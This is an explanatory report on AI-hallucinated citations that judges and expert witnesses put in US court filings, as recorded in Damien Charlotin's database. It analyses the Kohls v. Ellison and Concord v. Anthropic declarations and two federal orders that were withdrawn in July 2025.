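# AI-fabricated citations by judges and expert witnesses in Damien Charlotin's database of court cases

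## What the database records and how it labels the source of an error

An AI hallucination is false content that a generative AI system such as ChatGPT generates as if it were real. In legal work it is usually a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a court case, statute or article that does not exist. Since 2023, judges have found hundreds of these in papers from lawyers and from pro se litigants (people who appear in court without a lawyer). Far fewer came from expert witnesses, judges and arbitrators (private decision-makers who settle a dispute in place of a court), whom a court is supposed to be able to rely on.

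The best-known public record of these incidents is a database on the website of Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Charlotin teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po Paris, and for his doctorate at Cambridge he collected nearly 200,000 citations from international disputes. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, dates the hallucination project to April 2025, when Charlotin noticed how little data anyone had on the problem. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, used the database's figure of 239 cases of hallucination by American lawyers, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. Charlotin may have a commercial interest in the subject, since he used the database to develop an automated citation checker, PelAIkan, and offers demonstrations of it. But he told Robert that he did not think there were "that many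 cases, all things considered."

### The inclusion rule

The database lists court decisions, so it omits fake citations that no court has written about. To be included in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a decision must address the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and the court or tribunal must have "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes one exception, which he calls a judgment call, for "some judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed." He says he does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

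The main rule refers to "a party." Judges are not parties, and they rarely announce that they used AI, so the exception matters more for rulings than for briefs. By early August 2025, the list already included two US federal orders that their judges had withdrawn after readers found false material in them. Neither judge had explained the errors by then, and The Washington Times (2025) described AI's role as speculation. Both judges confirmed AI's role in October. A strict reading of the main rule would have kept the two orders off the list for those months.

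### The columns

Each row lists the case, the court, the date, the party using AI, the tool, the nature of the hallucination, the outcome and any monetary penalty, sometimes with a summary of the decision. The typical case resembles *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim with a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He found that they had acted in bad faith by continuing to defend the fake decisions after the court questioned them.

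Charlotin sorts the errors by kind and counts them. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quote and seven misrepresented cases. A false quote attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. A misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it does not say. A further heading, for outdated advice, covers things like repealed statutes. A quick search exposes most fabricated citations, but finding a false quote requires opening the source, and finding a misrepresented authority requires understanding the source well enough to see that it doesn't support the argument.

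The tool column usually doesn't name a tool. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 321 are marked "Implied" and 145 "Unidentified." Charlotin seems to use "Implied" mainly where nobody admitted using AI and the court, or Charlotin himself, inferred it from the look of the errors. The link to AI is therefore an inference for a large part of the database, though often a good one, since people seldom invent a plausible case name, volume and page number by accident.

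Nearly all entries in the "Party Using AI" column, the most important one here, are Lawyer or Pro Se Litigant, but Charlotin also uses labels such as Paralegal, Prosecutor, Expert and Judge. A November 2025 row labeled Expert records that a regional court in Darmstadt, Germany, reduced an expert's fees to zero over fabricated material. The copyright suit *Concord v. Anthropic* is also labeled Expert. Another November 2025 row, labeled Judge, records that Colombia's Supreme Court of Justice quashed an order containing two false quotes from case law.

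The labels correspond to different duties. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a court filing to first make a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts, and judges apply it to pro se litigants as well as lawyers. An expert typically gives evidence in an expert declaration, a written statement signed under penalty of perjury. Rule 11 does not govern a judge's own rulings. The remedy for an error in a ruling is for the judge to withdraw the order or for a court, usually a higher one, to vacate (cancel) it.

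Charlotin's labels don't consistently show who typed the prompt. In *Ramirez v. Humala*, from May 2025, a paralegal gathered fake cases with AI tools and a lawyer filed them unchecked, and Charlotin labelled the row "Paralegal." In *Garner v. Kadince*, from the same month, an unlicensed law clerk at a firm ran the ChatGPT query and the lawyers again failed to check the result, but the label is "Lawyer." The same ambiguity affects rulings, because law clerks and interns in a judge's chambers usually help with research and drafting. When the two federal judges finally explained the orders they had signed and later withdrawn, one blamed an intern's use of AI and the other a clerk's.

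Sometimes a court's fake citation comes from a lawyer. In many courts the winning side's lawyer writes a proposed order, a draft ruling for the judge to sign, and the judge may sign it without checking the citations. Labeling the source of that error as either the lawyer or the judge would be defensible. Filtering the database for "Judge" would miss cases where fake citations almost reached a ruling, because those are listed among the ordinary lawyer entries. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, two law firms paid $31,100 after AI-generated citations went into a brief. The special master, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle part of the case, wrote that the material had nearly made it into a judicial order, which he called "scary."

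### How many entries, and how few concern judges or experts

Charlotin at first found three or four examples a month, according to an Indian Express story quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*. By December 2025 the pace was five or six a day, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The programmer Simon Willison noted one of the earliest totals in *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*.

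| Date | Entries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| 3 August 2025 | nearly 250 | The Washington Times |
| November 2025 | 509 | Slashdot |
| December 2025 | 712 | Ochsner |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The total is still rising, but more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The latest figures may grow as people find older decisions. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better AI models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give some reason to doubt this. They ran the same 92 legal drafting prompts through eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around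 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. But their test stopped at models from late 2025, so newer models could still explain the fall in 2026.

Judges and experts account for a very small share of the database. Vaquill, a vendor, downloaded it on 12 October 2026 and sorted its 1,492 US rows by the party column. According to Vaquill's blog, 885 rows involved pro se litigants and 587 named a lawyer, which leaves about 20, or roughly 1.3%, for experts, judges, prosecutors and everyone else. The party column is free text and can hold two labels, such as "Lawyer; Judge." Vaquill put any row containing the word "lawyer" in the lawyer group, so that group could include rulings that adopted a lawyer's fake citation. Some of the 20 remaining rows, meanwhile, involve neither an expert nor a judge. The true number for the two groups could therefore be above or below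 20, but it is small either way.

The shares for experts and judges are so small that a few labelling mistakes would noticeably change them. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study from October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn read the orders behind 117 US rows that Charlotin had labelled as lawyers, paralegals or federal defenders. Two of the rows concerned pro se litigants and one was a duplicate. Two wrong labels in 117 is about 1.7%, a respectable error rate for a one-man project but more than the combined share that Vaquill found for experts, judges and the rest.

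About 90% of the law firms in Pfefferkorn's remaining 114 cases were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, and 56% of the cases came from the plaintiff's side. These figures don't cover experts, because Pfefferkorn left out entries with the Expert label. Pfefferkorn acknowledges in a later note that this excluded some high-profile matters, including *Concord v. Anthropic*. The study also left out entries with only the Judge label, though Pfefferkorn did warn that courts must "take care not to let nonexistent cases cited by counsel creep into court opinions."

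In August 2025 Charlotin told The Washington Times that four of his nearly 250 entries involved judicial rulings: the two federal orders, one ruling from a state court in Georgia and one from India. He knew of others in Latin America but had not been able to find them. In late October The Washington Times (2025) counted three US judges in the database, compared with 118 instances involving attorneys.

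Charlotin is not reassured by the small number. He said in August that, in terms of systemic damage, "it is immensely worse when a judge does it." He tied the errors to an older dispute about how much of an opinion judges should leave to their aides, and to the habit of pasting in strings of citations from earlier opinions, which would also carry a fake citation from one ruling into the next. He thinks more careful checking by clerks would not be enough, because at current workloads judges will keep delegating to clerks, AI or both, and some errors will get through.

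### Why the count is not a rate

An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his helpers can find the text. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Many of the referrals come from lawyers who set alerts on LexisNexis, a commercial legal search service, for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases." These alerts find opinions in which a judge criticizes someone.

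Such alerts miss much of the US court system. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) pointed out that most American cases run in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear on Westlaw, the other large search service. As one would expect, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found more federal cases (about 720) than state cases (about 340) in Charlotin's data. Foreign courts are even harder to cover, and Charlotin says that his US coverage is strong because American court information is more accessible.

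The database's 2,184 entries can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody has counted the filings, let alone the rulings, that people prepared with AI. The total also overstates the number of punishments, because many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries.

A judge's error takes an extra step to reach the database. When a brief cites a fake case, the opposing side has every reason to expose it, and the judge can write the opinion that gets it into the database. If the fake case is in the ruling, someone else has to tell the judge or go to a higher court. That is hardest for pro se litigants, who, as Liu and colleagues note, usually have no access to the commercial databases needed to check. And if a judge quietly replaces a bad order without mentioning AI, there is no text for a keyword alert to catch. On the other hand,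 other lawyers read published rulings closely because they want to cite them, and a judge caught with fake citations makes the news. On balance, the database probably misses a larger share of judges' errors than of lawyers' errors, but this is a guess about detection that can't be tested from the entries.

An audit could take a random sample of published rulings and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. No such study appears to exist. The closest work, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, uses briefs instead of rulings. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs, added 300 AI-written case summaries, and had AI models look for the errors. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0%, so a person would have to recheck many good citations that the model had flagged. The tool also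 found several real mistakes in briefs to state supreme courts that predated large language models. Any audit of rulings would therefore need older rulings for comparison, to separate errors introduced by AI from those that judges and their clerks were already making.

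## Expert declarations with invented sources: Kohls v. Ellison and Concord v. Anthropic

Charlotin's database lists "Expert" in the "Party Using AI" field for both *Kohls v. Ellison* and *Concord v. Anthropic*. In *Kohls*, the expert used AI himself, and the judge refused to consider any of his declaration. In *Concord*, a lawyer used it, the cited article was real, and the judge struck one paragraph of the expert's declaration.

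### A declaration in defense of Minnesota's deepfake law

*Kohls* began as a free-speech case over a 2023 Minnesota law that made it a crime to share certain deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. The law defines a deepfake as a recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would think it showed something its subject really said or did. It applies only if the subject did not consent and the sharer meant to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The penalty is up to 90 days in prison, or five years in aggravated cases.

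On 27 September 2024, Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson sued to overturn the law. Kohls makes AI parodies of politicians under the name Mr Reagan. Franson, a state legislator, had shared one of them, a mock campaign ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Two weeks after suing, they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

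Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, opposed the injunction on 1 November with declarations from Jevin West, who directs a University of Washington center that studies misinformation, and Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford. Hancock billed the state $600 an hour, according to Route Fifty's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024). American courts generally presume that the answer to false speech is more speech, and Ellison cited Hancock to argue that more speech would not be enough against deepfakes.

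The plaintiffs' lawyers looked up one of Hancock's sources, a 2023 article on deepfakes and political attitudes by "Hwang" and two others. The journal exists, but the pages he cited contain other articles. The link led to an error page, and the title didn't appear on Google or Bing. In mid-November the lawyers asked the court to exclude the declaration. The law professor Eugene Volokh then checked Hancock's other references and couldn't find a second article, as he reported on 19 November in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*. Charlotin credits opposing counsel with finding the fake citations, but Volokh seems to have found the second.

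Hancock explained himself in a new declaration on 27 November. He had given GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, some bullet points and asked it to draft paragraphs from them. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), he had left the word "[cite]" in his notes as a reminder to add references later. GPT-4o replaced these placeholders with references it generated, and Hancock pasted the text into Word and edited it without noticing. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) pointed out that he had meant one of the placeholders for an article he had written himself.

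### Two invented articles, not three

Charlotin's entry for *Kohls* lists "three non-existent academic articles," but Judge Laura Provinzino found that only two did not exist in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. She wrote that the third was real but that Hancock had credited it to the wrong authors. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) gives the same count. The order is the better authority on this point because Ellison conceded those facts.

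The database's figure may come from Hancock's opening sentence, where he acknowledged "three citation errors." The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, one of the two legal groups representing the plaintiffs, reproduces the sentence in *Acknowledgment of AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Declaration* (2024). The difference matters because a reader can still find a real article cited under the wrong authors' names and check whether it supports the claim.

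### The fight over a corrected version

Hancock apologized but maintained that the errors did not affect his opinions. "I stand firmly behind all of the substantive points in the declaration," he wrote, quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024). Ellison asked the court to accept a corrected version with real references. Because the filing deadline had passed, he had to show "excusable neglect." He argued that his office had relied on Hancock for the literature, had not known about the fake citations and had acted promptly after learning of them. He also said the substance of the declaration would stay the same.

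The plaintiffs objected on three grounds in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024):

- **Prejudice.** They had already answered the original declaration, and at that stage they had no way to demand documents about how Hancock wrote it. He said he could not remember exactly what he had typed into ChatGPT. They replied that ChatGPT keeps logs, and asked Ellison to have him preserve them.
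- **Delay.** The correction came 26 days after the deadline and 12 days after they had raised the problem. Volokh had confirmed the error in much less time.
- **Bad faith.** Ellison had admitted that the original contained fabrications but had not withdrawn it.

The charge of bad faith was weak. Ellison had told the court that he would not object to excluding the original declaration if it refused the corrected one. The plaintiffs themselves reported this concession in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024). The real dispute was therefore whether Hancock could submit a corrected declaration.

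The plaintiffs' best point on that question was in a footnote. Hancock had claimed that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than text-based misinformation, and in the corrected version he cited an editorial he had written, alone or with a co-author, to support this. The plaintiffs quoted a passage from the editorial reporting that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. The editorial then only speculated that deepfakes could have a greater impact. If the plaintiffs read it correctly, Hancock was replacing a fabricated citation with a real source that he misrepresented, and his claim that his opinions stood without the fake sources was weaker than it sounded. Provinzino did not rule on this.

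### Why the judge excluded the whole declaration

Provinzino issued her order on 10 January 2025. The plaintiffs wanted her to apply the *Daubert* test, the Supreme Court's 1993 standard for the reliability of expert evidence. She declined to apply it in full because the rules of evidence are looser at the injunction stage. Instead, she weighed each expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility."

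She found Hancock's explanation plausible, did not believe he had cited fake sources on purpose, and did not fault him for using AI in research. She was willing to assume that his points were accurate. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources in it "shatters his credibility with this Court." She was particularly troubled that Hancock normally used software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so here. She expected more care with a sworn statement than with a journal article, especially from an expert on AI and misinformation. She decided not to consider his testimony and therefore denied as moot the request to correct it.

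Provinzino's reasoning was more about Hancock as a witness than about his declaration, so correcting the citations could not save it. There is a good argument for this approach, because a judge has to take much of an expert's statement on trust, and the references are among the few parts a non-expert can check. If some of them are fake, the judge has less reason to trust the rest. The argument against it is that the remedy was broader than the error. The plaintiffs had at first accepted that Hancock was well published in the field, and Provinzino could have disregarded only the passages that depended on the bad citations. She treated him more severely than anyone treated the two federal judges who withdrew their own faulty orders later that year.

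Other courts soon applied her words to lawyers. In a case involving the company Hoosiervac, an Indiana judge quoted her line about shattered credibility when recommending a $15,000 penalty for a lawyer who had cited three fake cases in three briefs. The court eventually imposed $6,000, according to Charlotin.

### The exclusion did not decide the injunction

Provinzino admitted the declaration of the second expert, West. The plaintiffs had objected only to its final paragraph, in which West drew conclusions about whether counterspeech works, and had accepted the rest as background. They also argued that West had dismissed regulating misinformation when he wrote about it in a 2020 book. Provinzino found that they had quoted the book selectively, because West and his co-author gave an argument later in the same paragraph that could justify regulation.

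The state defeated the injunction motion the same day without Hancock's help. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Provinzino held that Kohls lacked standing, meaning an injury that allowed him to sue, because he labeled his videos as parody and the law did not cover parody. Franson had standing because she had shared the Harris video without a label. But she had waited more than 16 months to seek an injunction against a law she had voted for, so Provinzino did not accept that the harm was urgent.

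The experts had addressed whether the law was constitutional, a question Provinzino never reached. In a footnote she called their opinions "largely irrelevant" to her decision. She did use West's declaration once, against the state that had hired him. Ellison argued that nobody would find the Harris video realistic. Provinzino answered with West's statement that people often can't tell whether a deepfake is real, and concluded that Franson could sue.

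The plaintiffs appealed on standing and delay. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed on both points, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court therefore did not endorse how Provinzino had handled Hancock. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page that the institute has kept updating, reports that the appeals court later refused to rehear the case and that the suit is on hold for possible coordination with a similar one by X Corp. The constitutional question remains open. Hancock's role also remains open in principle, because Provinzino excluded his testimony only for the injunction motion.

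### A real article under a false name

*Concord v. Anthropic* is a copyright suit by music publishers over song lyrics and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The publishers wanted records of users' prompts and Claude's answers as evidence, and the court had decided that a statistically significant sample would be enough. The two sides disagreed about how large the sample should be. Anthropic relied on a declaration by one of its data scientists, a Ms. Chen, who proposed a 25% margin of error, while the publishers wanted 5%.

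One footnote in Chen's declaration cited an article in *The American Statistician*. At a hearing on 13 May 2025, the publishers' lawyers told Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen that no such article existed and that its supposed authors had never worked together. Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to explain.

Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, responded two days later. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), she swore that a colleague had found a real article through a Google search to further support Chen's testimony. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. It also introduced smaller wording errors into two other citations. The lawyers who checked Chen's declaration corrected the volume and page numbers, opened the link and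 read the article, but did not notice that its title differed from the one in the citation.

In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers cited *Kohls* and asked van Keulen to strike Chen's whole declaration. They argued that Dukanovic could not testify to how Chen had prepared her analysis or whether Chen had used Claude herself. They also disputed that the real article supported Chen's proposal of 25% as a settled standard. The article suggests a range from 10% to 50% and does not single out 25%.

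Judging by the court papers, the label "Expert" is wrong for this entry. Dukanovic admitted under oath that she had run the prompt, and van Keulen's ruling contains no finding that Chen used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) was updated to attribute the error to the lawyers, and Charlotin keeps the label but links to counsel's explanation. Because of the label, Pfefferkorn's study of lawyers missed an error by one of the largest US law firms. The case shows that large firms with formal citation checks make these mistakes too.

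### One paragraph struck

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (23 May 2025), Van Keulen called the false citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but found the problem less grave than it had first appeared. She rejected the comparison with *Kohls*, where Provinzino had warned against giving up independent judgment for ready-made AI answers, because the article existed, the link worked, and a person had found it. She struck only paragraph 9 of Chen's declaration, which relied on the article. (Charlotin's entry mistakenly records this as part of a "brief".) She added that the error undermined the declaration's overall credibility and that this was a factor in her conclusion.

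It is hard to tell how much the error hurt Anthropic. Both sides expected about 6 in every 100,000 records to be relevant. For an expected share p and a margin of error ε, measured relative to p, the standard formula for the sample size at 95% confidence is 1.96² × (1 − p) / (ε² × p). Anthropic's 25% margin requires about 1 million records, and the publishers' 5% margin requires about 25.6 million. Van Keulen chose a margin of about 11.3% and ordered 5 million, roughly five times Anthropic's figure and a fifth of the publishers'. But the two experts had between them already accepted margins from 10% to 25% as statistically valid, so she might have chosen a similar figure even if the citation had been correct.

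The third error in *Kohls*, like the main one in *Concord*, was citing a real article with the wrong authors. If Hancock had made only that mistake, a court following van Keulen's reasoning would probably have struck a paragraph at most. Unlike the Darmstadt court, Provinzino did not reduce the expert's fee.

### Asking the expert about AI

Provinzino did not penalize Ellison's lawyers, and she accepted that they had not known about the fake citations. But she reminded them that they cannot delegate their personal duty under Rule 11. She suggested that a reasonable inquiry "may now require attorneys to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI" and what they did to verify the output. A trial court's order does not bind other courts, but her suggestion is practical for lawyers who, like Ellison's, leave the academic literature to the expert.

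The questions would probably have worked in *Kohls*. Hancock openly described his use of GPT-4o once the problem was public, and asking him how he had verified the references would have revealed that he had skipped his usual software. Ellison's lawyers could also have clicked the link to the "Hwang" article, which led to an error page.

In *Concord*, if Dukanovic's account is right, asking Chen about AI would have revealed nothing, because the lawyers introduced the error while formatting her footnotes. They opened the link but still missed the false title. Catching the error required comparing the cited title and authors with the article itself. Van Keulen doubted that a person doing a manual check could have overlooked a completely different title. She also pointed to a standing order by Judge Eumi Lee, who presides over the case, requiring a certification that the lead trial lawyer has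 "personally verified the content's accuracy." Anthropic's lawyers had provided neither the certification nor the verification. Dukanovic told the court that they had since added several levels of review.

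## Two US federal orders withdrawn in July 2025

On 23 July 2025, two federal trial judges withdrew rulings in unrelated cases. In each case, lawyers for the losing side had found false material in the ruling. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder suit, and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had blocked a state law on diversity programs. Neals later issued a new ruling with the same result. An appeals court removed Wingate from his case in October 2026.

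### Three dismissals cited as reasons not to dismiss

In *In re CorMedix*, shareholders accuse the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. CorMedix asked Neals to dismiss the suit, and he refused in an opinion of 30 June 2025. On 22 July Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, sent Neals a list of errors in the opinion but did not ask him to reconsider the decision. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes three earlier cases that, according to Lichtman, the opinion misstated. All three concern how shareholders can show scienter, the knowledge or intent on the defendant's part that they must show to prove fraud.

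| Case | What Neals's opinion reported | What the court had done |
|---|---|---|
| *Dang v. Amarin* (New Jersey, 2024) | The court applied a doctrine that presumes a company knows about problems with its core products | Rejected the shareholders' arguments under that doctrine and dismissed the suit |
| *Intelligroup* (New Jersey, 2007) | Executives made actionable misstatements by certifying accounts despite knowing of serious control failures | Declined to infer knowledge from the certifications and dismissed the suit |
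| *Stichting Pensioenfonds v. Verizon* (cited as New York, 2021) | Access to internal emails and memos supported a finding of scienter | In what may be the intended decision (New Jersey, 2025), rejected the scienter arguments and dismissed; emails and memos did not come up |

All three errors favored the shareholders. Lichtman also listed five quotes that do not appear in the decisions the opinion attributed them to, and two that the opinion attributed to the defendants. The last two are arguably the most serious, because a securities fraud case depends on what the company said. One quoted CorMedix's chief executive as claiming to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing," although nobody in the case had alleged that the executive said this.

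Charlotin records one fabricated case, two misrepresented cases and five false quotes. He seems to count the *Verizon* citation as fabricated because the court and year were wrong. In *Kohls*, by contrast, Judge Provinzino treated an article cited with the wrong authors as a real source.

Neals withdrew the opinion the day after Lichtman's letter. According to an entry on the docket, the court's public list of filings in a case, he had entered the opinion in error. His chambers declined to comment. Lichtman had not mentioned AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. In late August, Neals issued a corrected opinion in which he again refused to dismiss the suit. As Charlotin notes, Neals did not mention in the new opinion what had happened to the old one.

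The unchanged result could mean that the false citations didn't affect the decision. In ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, says that most judges discuss each issue with a law clerk before the clerk writes a draft, so the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. If Neals did the same, the research may have been a search for cases supporting a decision he had already made, which would also explain why all three errors favored one side. This is a guess. Even if it is correct, the losing side is entitled to the judge's real reasons, and it can't appeal effectively against reasons based on cases that came out the other way.

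### The opinion had already reached another lawsuit

Before the opinion's errors became widely known, the plaintiffs' lawyers in another securities suit against a biopharma company cited it in a notice of supplemental authority, which a party files to alert the court to a new ruling after submitting its main arguments. They told Bloomberg Law they would withdraw the notice after lawyers at the firm Cooley pointed out some of the errors, ABA Journal reported.

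This is good evidence that a false statement can pass from a ruling in one case into a filing in another, but it doesn't show that a second judge relied on the statement, and ABA Journal doesn't report that one did. Cooley's lawyers had a reason to look for weaknesses in the opinion. A judge or clerk with no stake in the outcome might have trusted a federal court's description of *Dang* or *Intelligroup* without reading either case.

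Neals later wrote that withdrawing the opinion had "swiftly" avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel." He acted quickly once he knew, but the opinion had been public for more than three weeks, long enough for lawyers in another case to cite it.

### A restraining order with invented parties

*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* challenges House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training or keeping offices or courses that promote certain listed concepts. A school that does not correct a first violation within 30 days can lose state funds after a second. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organizations sued in June 2025. On 20 July Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law until the judge can consider a longer injunction.

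The Fifth Circuit, which heard the state's later appeal, went through the errors in that order. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, and Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, summarize its findings:

- **Parties.** Wingate named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. He also listed two state officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them.
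- **The law's text.** He attributed four phrases to the bill that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias."
- **Facts.** He wrote that three universities had already canceled diversity programs because of the law. There was no evidence of this in the record.
- **Declarations.** He cited sworn statements from four people who, the appeals court found, "may not even exist."

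Most of these errors were about the case itself, whereas AI hallucinations in briefs are usually about the law. Checking them did not require a legal database, because the complaint listed the plaintiffs. The state's lawyers reported the problems within two days.

### The replacement and the "clerical" explanation

Wingate removed the order from the docket and replaced it with a corrected version. The court stamped the new version 20 July, the date of the original, although Wingate had signed it on 22 July. On 28 July Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, asked him to explain the errors and to post both versions. Her office argued that press reports had repeated the false passages and that the confusion would be hard to clear up with the original "erased from the docket," according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

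Wingate refused on 1 August, writing that "No further explanation is warranted," according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He blamed clerical errors and relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge correct clerical mistakes and oversights. He also noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order.

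The state had the better argument. A wrong date or a misspelled name is a clerical mistake, but four witnesses who may not exist were part of the evidence for blocking a law. Wingate said the correction did not affect the substance of his ruling. It may not have changed the result, but it removed some of his stated reasons for it.

The corrected version also cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which it attributed to the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, according to Robinson, before Wingate declared on 1 August that the corrected order was the controlling one.

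Charlotin's entry for the Mississippi order also omitted the fabricated case. As of May 2026, it listed one false quote from a legal rule and five misrepresented exhibits or submissions. A count of rulings with invented case law in the database at that time would have left out one of the best-known examples.

### Senator Grassley's questions

Neither judge had publicly explained the errors by October 2025, when Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both. In his letter to Neals of 6 October, Grassley (2025) described the errors that CorMedix's lawyers had reported. He asked the judges whether they or their staff had used generative AI or entered confidential case information into it. He also wanted the original orders back on the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting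 Error-Ridden Rulings*. The letter to Wingate set a deadline of 13 October, though News From The States noted that it was not a subpoena.

Both judges replied later that month through the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the agency that supports the federal judiciary. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which violated the policies of Neals's chambers and the law school. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. He added that the clerk had not entered any confidential material.

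Each judge said the errors were missed because his chambers had put an early draft on the docket before its usual review, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. This is plausible for the two original orders, but it does not explain why *Cousins*, a case that does not exist, was still in Wingate's corrected version. Either the usual review, which FedScoop reports includes cite-checking tools, missed the fake case, or Wingate issued a second order without that review just after the state had warned him about the first.

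The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also summarizes the new precautions the judges described. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every cited case attached to the final version. Printing the cases should prevent another fabricated citation like *Cousins*, because a clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist. It would do less to prevent misrepresented cases like those in *CorMedix*, unless someone also reads the printouts. Neals replaced his verbal ban on using AI to draft opinions with a written one and added a multi-level review. The review is probably more useful, since the intern had already broken the verbal ban.

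### Whether to keep the faulty originals public

Both judges told Grassley that, for transparency, they had posted notices on the docket that the inaccurate opinion had been removed. In August, Wingate had given a different reason for refusing to restore his original opinion: he had corrected the record, told the parties and made the new version the controlling order.

A notice of removal doesn't show readers, or an appeals court reviewing the case, what the judge got wrong. The Fifth Circuit saw Wingate's original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and the court called itself "lucky" that the state had done so. There is a reasonable case for taking down a false ruling, because people may cite it, as they did in *CorMedix*. But the state had asked Wingate to restore the original as a superseded order, which would have warned readers not to rely on it while keeping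 the text available.

### Interim guidance for federal courts

The federal judiciary had no permanent policy on AI when these orders came out. An advisory task force issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eight days after both judges withdrew their rulings. In its reply to Grassley, the Administrative Office described the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions" that allow courts to use and experiment with AI tools. It also recommends considering whether to disclose the use of AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The office said the suggestions were temporary while it developed more permanent policies. FedScoop reported that Neals called his own written ban a stopgap until "definitive guidance" arrived.

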